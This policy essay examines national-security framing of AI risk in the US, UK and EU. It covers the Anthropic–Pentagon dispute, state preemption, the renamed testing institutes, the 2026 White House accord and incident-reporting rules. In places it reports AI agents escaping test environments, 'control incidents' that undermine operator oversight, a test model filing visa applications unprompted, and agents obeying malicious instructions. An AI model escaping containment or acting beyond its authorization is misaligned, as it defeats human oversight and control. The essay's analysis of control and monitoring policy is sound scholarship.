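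The last difference is whether a technical fix exists. Engineers know how to reduce emissions, and the obstacle is deciding who pays. Scientists can usually develop vaccines and drugs against a known microbe, and programmers can repair a known flaw, though attackers soon find others. Some dangers from AI, such as theft of model weights, also have conventional remedies. But nobody has a proven method for keeping control of a system more capable than its makers, so a government that declared an emergency over that danger would not yet know which remedy to fund.

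| | Climate change | Cyberattacks | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it suggests for AI | A security framing can bring attention and planning without addressing the cause, and a new president can end it | Agencies and budgets grow easily, while voluntary norms last but states break them | Money follows an attack faster than a warning, and countries that share data will want a share of the benefits |
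| Speed | Damage builds over decades, while AI capabilities change within months | Attacks are as fast as an AI incident, but nobody has to train an attacker for months in a visible data center | Flu spreads in weeks and HIV over years, while copies of an AI model can spread in minutes |
| Private ownership | Emitters are everywhere, while a few companies build frontier AI | The closest match, though networks have millions of owners | Regulators approve vaccines before sale, while most AI models need no approval |
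| A named rival | None, whereas Washington names China in AI | Several, but blame is often hard to prove, and chip controls do not depend on proving an attack | None for natural outbreaks, terrorists for biodefense |
| A technical fix | Known but costly, whereas no one has a proven way to control superhuman AI | Repairs work one flaw at a time, and nobody can recall published model weights to repair them | Vaccines and drugs work against known microbes, with no equivalent yet for loss of control |

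## Did the security framing legitimize military AI and weaker regulation?

Critics argue that the security framing of AI has had side effects, much as Congress's funding of biodefense against terrorism led many more people to handle dangerous microbes. Some say that talk of an arms race and of human extinction made it easier for armed forces to use unproven AI. Others say that fear of China gave companies and politicians a reason to block safety rules at home. A government could use unproven military AI without blocking safety rules, or the reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

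### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute make the most detailed case that the language of AI safety helped lower military standards. The paper builds on the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr argued that experts should estimate how often a machine will kill people, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of that risk to accept. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts make that decision themselves. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

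Engineers turn such a limit into a requirement for a particular machine. On one common scale, a protective system in the strictest class may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and one in the loosest class up to once in ten. A safety case is the argument, backed by evidence, that a machine meets its requirement in the place where people will use it.

AI companies use some terms from engineering and cybersecurity differently than those fields do. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes targets derived from a safety case, whereas engineers set the target first and use the safety case to show that the machine meets it. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to test whether an organization notices and responds, but in AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. Companies also promise that their models will not cause a catastrophe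 without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

Their argument has four steps. No public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. Companies and AI safety organizations have created their own tests instead. Defense officials, who know "safety case" as a military term, may take these tests as proof that a model meets military standards. And warnings about China or extinction persuade officials that waiting for better evidence would be more dangerous than fielding a flawed system.

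The first two steps are easy to confirm, because companies publish their safety frameworks and none of them is based on a limit set by a legislature. The evidence for the third is thinner. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to evaluate generative AI for defense. The group looked at models' general capabilities instead of their performance in specific military jobs, and its work ended with a new office for "rapid" experiments. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that little is known about how this office will test systems, and they name no official who approved a system because a company had called it safe. For the fourth step they rely largely on opinion articles, including one by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, on keeping America's lead in AI, and one by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt on the "nuclear-level" risk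 of superintelligence. These articles are good evidence of what their writers wanted, but not of why the Pentagon acted.

Their examples from the war in Gaza illustrate the risks of undertested AI. Israeli forces chose targets partly from intercepted conversations that general-purpose models had transcribed and translated, although such models handle Arabic poorly. Another Israeli program used cell phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none. But Israel was at war with Hamas rather than competing with China, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its officers relied on an AI company's safety case. Commercial models also met resistance within the American armed forces, where the Navy's chief information officer warned that they had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using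 them in operations.

Khlaaf and Myers West also refuse to judge military AI by comparing it with people, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to assume a program is as safe as a person just because they have the same error rate. Still, a commander choosing between a program and an exhausted analyst will want to know which makes more mistakes.

### Why companies changed their rules on military use

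One way to test the theory is to look at the reasons companies gave for relaxing their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. It said that some national security work, such as making cybersecurity tools with a Pentagon research agency, fit its mission. That November Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and contractors, and Nick Clegg, one of its executives, argued that American open models needed to succeed over Chinese ones. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Google's leaders justified the change by saying that "democracies should lead" in a global competition.

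Meta and Google gave rivalry as a reason for working with the military, and none of the three companies argued that the danger of extinction required it. This supports the part of the charge about the arms race but not the part about existential risk. The companies also stood to earn money from defense contracts, a motive they were unlikely to present as their main reason.

The Pentagon probably would have bought AI without the security framing. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Google worked on Maven until thousands of its employees protested, which also led to Google's 2018 pledge. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and its AI budget more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. But the leading laboratories became more willing to take part. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI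 and xAI. Executives could defend these contracts to their staff more easily if they believed, or said, that democracies were in a race. That is a reasonable inference, but proving it would take internal records of the companies' decisions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a stronger reputation for caution than its competitors, so its dealings with the Pentagon are a good test of whether safety language made military use easier. Anthropic gave its account in an October 2026 court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.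 Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

The talks collapsed the next month. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the Pentagon did not want private vendors dictating how it used technology it had acquired. The Pentagon could have bought from another vendor, but Hegseth also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

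In March the Pentagon sent Anthropic notices under two laws, and the company challenged them in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She cited an internal memo in which officials raised the company's risk level because it was talking to the press. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and had given Anthropic no chance to correct the misunderstanding.

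On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the department considered "contractually authorized and necessary". The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They relied on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in the statute, which they took to cover arranging, operating or controlling a product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not mean to cover honest, open enforcement of restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply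 chain risk* (2026).

The dispute is a clear case of national securitization, though an unusual one because the supposed threat was an American company. Hegseth acted on urgent security grounds and skipped the notice the law normally requires. One court accepted this and the other did not, so it is still uncertain whether the securitization has succeeded. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

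The Pentagon did not always act as if Claude were dangerous. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Officials could answer that replacing software during a war takes time. The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, but the company's petition mentions only the two remaining limits. He may have meant the company's ordinary terms, or the terms before Anthropic made concessions.

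Anthropic supplied the military despite its safety concerns, but those concerns also led it to refuse two uses and lose the business. This fits poorly with the idea that AI safety organizations simply make it easier for militaries to adopt AI. The best evidence for that idea came late in the dispute. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. The think tank was using Anthropic's warnings to support the Pentagon's position, although officials had blacklisted the company months before.

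The case is also awkward for Khlaaf and Myers West because both sides can appeal to Starr. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding what the armed forces may do, and Starr also thought technologists should not make such decisions. But he wanted them made democratically, and Congress has not passed a law on either of the uses that Anthropic refused. If the appeals court's reading stands, the Pentagon could treat other suppliers' limits on military use as a security risk too. The case is the best-documented example of the security framing weakening limits on military AI, and officials, not safety researchers, were responsible for it.

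### Win first, regulate later

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri examines the "Regulation Sacrifice," his term for the belief that each month of extra speed in AI does more for national security than any safety rule. On this view, a country should take the lead now and write the rules later. Abiri sets aside whether the race exists and asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win it. He argues that the plan makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

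He argues that leads are short, pointing to how quickly AI gets cheaper. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

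His case that regulation does little harm to innovation is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to testing requirements for AI models. On security, he expects a lack of rules to lead soon to more cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then to easier access to biological weapons, and finally to the release of highly capable systems that nobody can control.

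The rapid spread of AI also creates a problem for his own proposal, since one country's safeguards do less good when developers elsewhere soon catch up. Short leads weaken the case for giving up safety rules, but they mean domestic rules are not enough.

Abiri thoroughly documents the use of the China argument against regulation. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that state rules might hurt the economy and "undermine" national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment, but also to build the ability to test powerful models. Abiri can't show how much these submissions changed policy, since Trump had already promised to remove Biden's rules.

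Abiri finds a milder version of the same pattern in China. When Beijing completed its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement that services obtain a license in advance, but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Some scholars believe the government relaxed the rules to help its companies compete. Abiri admits the evidence is circumstantial, because officials deliberate in private.

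### The fight over state AI laws

The clearest test of this argument was the campaign for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Ted Cruz, who had championed it, in the majority. Many senators who talked about beating China did not think it required blocking their own states from regulating AI. In the terms of securitization theory, supporters made a securitizing move, and the Senate, the audience whose approval they needed, rejected it.

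Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order's opening explicitly used the race framing to attack regulation, describing a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome rules.

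The framing is harder to connect to what happened in particular states. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The passages of the letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) do not mention China. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with almost 70 percent of the vote. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Fear of an expensive lawsuit could explain that decision without any concern about China.

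Industry groups also made other arguments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated from its own assumptions that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. At a debate on December 1, 2026, the association's president, Matt Schruers, stressed the cost of following 50 sets of rules, especially for small businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A company could want one national rule for that reason, regardless of competition with China.

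States kept regulating AI despite the race framing. By the association's count, they considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the association had asked him to veto it. The number of laws is a crude measure of regulation, though, because it can rise while individual laws become weaker, as Colorado's did.

### Security as a reason to regulate

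In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but required audits of the leading AI laboratories every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applied only to developers of the largest models and stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

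Then voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and the election moved the bill further toward regulation than two years of argument about China had moved it away. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill, which would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one and require developers to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

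Security arguments have also persuaded Congress to consider stricter rules. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add chip controls to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips or using them remotely. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus that aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership and plans to draw on intelligence officials when an AI system fails. But most of the chip proposals restrict foreign buyers, while the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed by December 2026, would apply to American developers.

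## What did safety advocates gain by working through national-security institutions?

Some people who feared that AI might escape human control took their case to security officials because they thought nobody else in Washington would act on it. The policy-leverage defense is that this choice was sensible. Its supporters can admit that security language encourages a race and still argue that the alternative was no policy at all. To judge this defense, one has to know what the advocates obtained, how long it lasted, and what others won in the same years without help from security agencies.

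### The policy-leverage defense

The least disputed premise in the case for working through national-security institutions is that some dangers from AI are security threats in the ordinary sense. A defense ministry would have reason to care about them without any theory of superintelligence. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, citing the head of the National Security Agency, that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) also gives an anonymous official's milder account, in which Mythos found weaknesses during a test. That September Anthropic described five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

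Supporters add that security agencies have expertise, secrecy and legal powers that civilian bodies lack. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, where American law keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret, so a company can't check on its own whether its model reveals it. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the two had built a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

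Supporters also claim that security arguments win over people in both parties who would reject the same policy under another name. In 2024 Nick Whitaker of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote an AI policy playbook in consultation with Leopold Aschenbrenner. It recommended oversight of the training of the strongest models, mandatory reporting of AI failures, and more money for safety research. It also implied that the government could hold back a dangerous model, which SB 1047, the California bill that technology investors were fighting at the time, did not. In a commentary reproduced by Phib, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked, "Is it not the same policy?" if officials restrict exports for the sake of national security instead of existential risk. He also noted that the economist Tyler Cowen had linked to the playbook despite strongly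 opposing the kind of oversight it recommended.

The last premise is that civilian routes were blocked. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Mowshowitz thought a successful campaign in Washington had created "allergic reactions" to any mention of the most serious risks. As Trump's return to office became more likely, some safety supporters reasoned that security officials would have more influence with Republicans than they themselves would.

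The claims about party support and blocked routes are weaker than the other two. A link from Cowen is a small concession. Large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans already favor more regulation of AI, according to polling that Business Standard cites, so voters didn't need a security argument to persuade them. Politicians did, but they heard national-security arguments from both sides. Trump says that regulation would let China win. The Business Standard article counters that Chinese companies depend on distilling American models. It uses a comparison from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which the United States is a speedboat towing a Chinese water skier, who slows down if the boat does. So far Trump has preferred the argument against regulation.

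### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The fullest statement of this defense by a safety advocate is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Two years after his Center for AI Safety published its warning about human extinction, Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security". They listed three threats to the nation: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. The third put the danger that had worried Bostrom on a list that a defense ministry could use, though they concede that it is the least understood of the three.

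They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger one, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. They also reject both lifting all restrictions and launching a government project to seize a monopoly. They propose deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, along with keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and strengthening the country's economy and armed forces.

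Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard for loss of control than most security writers. They want governments to keep the risk near three in a million, which was the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test. They fear that officials in a race would accept a risk above 10 percent, more than 30,000 times as high.

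The security argument had a drawback for safety advocates. The same paper calls it increasingly essential for states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and bring AI into military command, and a reader drawn by its warnings about control might not have agreed to that. *Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence promising but argues that it could only slow AI development, not halt it for good, and that it could lead to war. If developers learned to protect their data centers against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted the deterrence plan. The proposals about chips, stolen weights and misuse have had more success, partly because officials were already interested in them.

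### Fifteen months of mandatory reports

The strongest legal power that safety advocates gained came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep the army supplied during the Korean War. It lets the president demand information from companies in industries that matter to defense. Biden's executive order of October 2023, which RAND researchers helped draft, used this power to require reports from AI developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had needed by then, had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly.

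This is what defenders of the approach would expect. Congress would not have passed such a requirement in 2023, and an old security statute allowed the president to impose one without it. But bypassing Congress also made the requirement fragile. Critics said that a wartime production law was no basis for supervising software, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the whole order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before officials had finished the regulation, ending the reporting requirement after less than 15 months.

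The episode also counts against the claim that security arguments appeal to both parties. Biden had justified the reports as a matter of national defense, but Republicans still treated them as a Democratic attempt to control the industry. One part of the requirement, its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, survived in the law on frontier models that California legislators wrote in 2025.

### Two institutes change their names

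Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most advanced models. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech.

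Researchers who study discrimination lost a possible ally when the institute changed its name. Those who worry about loss of control lost little, because the institute kept publishing, continued its research on how to keep AI systems under human control, and in 2025 began funding outside work on alignment. But the new name brought no new legal powers. The institute has never had the power to demand access to a model, and the binding law on the most powerful models that Labour promised in 2024 has not appeared.

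The American institute began in the same month, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, and by August 2024 it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Critics of securitization make a similar complaint, but Lutnick was defending the companies. The center still tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also took on the competitive task of comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. Its unfavorable comparison, published that September, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions.

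Weapons-related testing survived a president who disliked the word "safety", which is the best evidence for the policy-leverage defense. Later events are harder for its supporters to explain. In April 2026 the White House abruptly asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the center.

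Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) use a classified test to decide what level of hacking ability counts as dangerous. The NSA's director then decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that developers who take part are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive the model. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

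In the autumn the administration renamed the civilian center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and it has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

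The center has still produced useful work. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the center. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, and their willingness didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. Correct answers do not show that a beginner could make a chemical weapon, and Scale sells services to both AI companies and the government. But the finding about poor refusals gives developers something specific to fix, and the public learned of it only because a private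 company chose to announce it.

### Finding the chips

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends updating the software built into AI chips so that officials can check where the chips are. A server in Singapore, for example, could send a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and measure how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometers a second, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back. The chip is therefore within 750 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the secret code from the chip.

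Location checks on chips suit the policy-leverage defense because they serve several purposes. A defense official wants them in order to catch smugglers, and a safety researcher wants them because any future treaty limiting the training of dangerous models would require knowing where the chips are. Supporters can also argue for them without mentioning China, on the grounds that a country should be able to enforce its own export laws.

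In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act to require such checks. In July Trump's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea, and a House committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. Nvidia objected to any hidden controls in its products. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A check designed with one country's security agencies is hard to turn into a neutral arms-control tool, even if the technology would be the same.

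### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

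Public alarm seems to have contributed at least as much to the accord as safety advocates' years of work with security officials and their access to the Pentagon. According to the Associated Press, Trump changed several policies after an Anthropic engineer resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. But when he decided to act, he turned to security officials. He put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael.

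On October 9 the force went further than the accord. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the force declared that AI companies must report and repair security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had already told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, none of which went through. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force called the requirement a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Whitaker's playbook had recommended mandatory incident reporting two years earlier. Trump's officials announced it in security terms, without the kind of legal basis that Biden had claimed.

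A week later the renamed center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices to help companies that train and test advanced models deal with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions, without being told to, that undermine its operator's rules or human oversight. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should give agents as little access as possible, have a plan for shutting them down, bring in independent auditors, and restart only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They should also report incidents and near-misses to the center and the NSA. The NSA, an intelligence agency, was now giving advice on the problem that researchers around Bostrom had worked on for a decade. It is the most encouraging document of the year for advocates who hoped that security officials would learn to take loss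 of control seriously.

On December 3 the administration met the signatories and set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. By the January date it will also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its commitments. But each company chooses its own auditor and can restrict what that auditor sees, and the government has not said how it will check compliance.

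### What legislatures passed in the meantime

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, mainly to protect people's safety and fundamental rights. After ChatGPT, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, over objections from France, Germany and Italy. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The code of practice that helps companies comply includes loss of control among the risks they should assess. The act exempts systems used solely for military, defense or national-security purposes, so it does not cover the weapons and spying that worry many critics of military AI.

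In California, Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control, and to report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An earlier Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring or promotion and requires them to tell workers when they use it. Security officials would be unlikely to take up employment discrimination.

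These laws undermine the premise that civilian routes were blocked. State Senator Scott Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 was defeated in 2024, got a narrower law passed within a year.

| Measure | Route | What it obtained | Does it bind? | Did it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Defense Production Act (2023) | Security | Information on the largest models | Yes, while it lasted | No, Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
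| US testing institute | Civilian, then increasingly security | Tests for weapons-related abilities | No | Yes, with two new names; it stopped publishing its assessments in 2026 |
| UK testing institute | Civilian, with a security focus since 2025 | Tests and published research | No | Yes, from Conservative to Labour |
| June 2026 order on cyber testing | Security | Up to 30 days' early access | No | Not yet tested |
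| Chip-location checks | Security | A bill that a House committee approved | Not without a law | Not yet tested |
| White House accord (2026) | Presidential agreement | Promises of controls, auditors and board review | No | Not yet tested |
| Incident-reporting order (2026) | Security | A demand to report and repair | The White House says so, but named no penalty | Not yet tested |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Normal politics | Risk assessment, incident reports, power to withdraw models | Yes | Yes, through the 2024 European elections, though the EU has postponed duties for high-risk uses |
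| California's SB 53 (2025) | Normal politics | Published safety plans, incident reports | Yes | Not yet tested |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Normal politics | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 | Not yet tested |
| Illinois employment law (2024) | Normal politics | Protection from discriminatory AI at work | Yes | Not yet tested |

The table leaves out chip export controls, the only binding security measure that has outlasted a president, because they restrict foreign buyers and place no safety requirements on American developers. Otherwise, it is fairly clear that legislatures produced duties with penalties, while the security route produced access, expertise and promises. But most of the laws are too new for anyone to know whether companies will obey them, and Congress may still override the states. None of the statutes gives officials a way to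 test for nuclear secrets, so a government that wanted both enforceable duties and such testing would need both routes.

It is also unclear how separate the security and legislative routes were. Advocates who briefed security officials about biological weapons may have made the danger more familiar to others, including state legislators. If so, the security campaign deserves some of the credit for SB 53, though nobody has traced that influence.

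### What security agencies want in return

The most common objection is that security institutions set their own aims. Mowshowitz expected officials to adopt a safety plan without understanding the reasons for its precautions, then to "strip away or cripple" them while speeding up everything else. The June order partly supports his prediction, since the framework tests models for hacking ability but not for other dangers. Britain's institute dropped bias from its agenda. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, which overshadowed privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The October practices are evidence against the objection, since the NSA put its name to guidance about AI systems that misbehave without being told to.

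Critics also object that security agencies close debate, and the record supports them on this point. The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key ones, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

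The government has a good reason to classify the test itself, because an adversary who saw it would learn which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) grants this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that researchers and smaller companies cannot learn how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Secrecy also hinders a young science. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that no standard method exists for testing AI agents. Older tests check only the result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way. Researchers usually find flaws like this by criticizing one another's published tests.

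The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would keep the test classified. Federally funded research centers, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers, would check the standards before officials applied them. The NSA's director would then no longer both set the standard and judge who meets it. The standards agency would publish the criteria for companies that want early access to new models. Officials could adopt both ideas without a new law. A critic such as Hickok would still want Congress to receive a summary.

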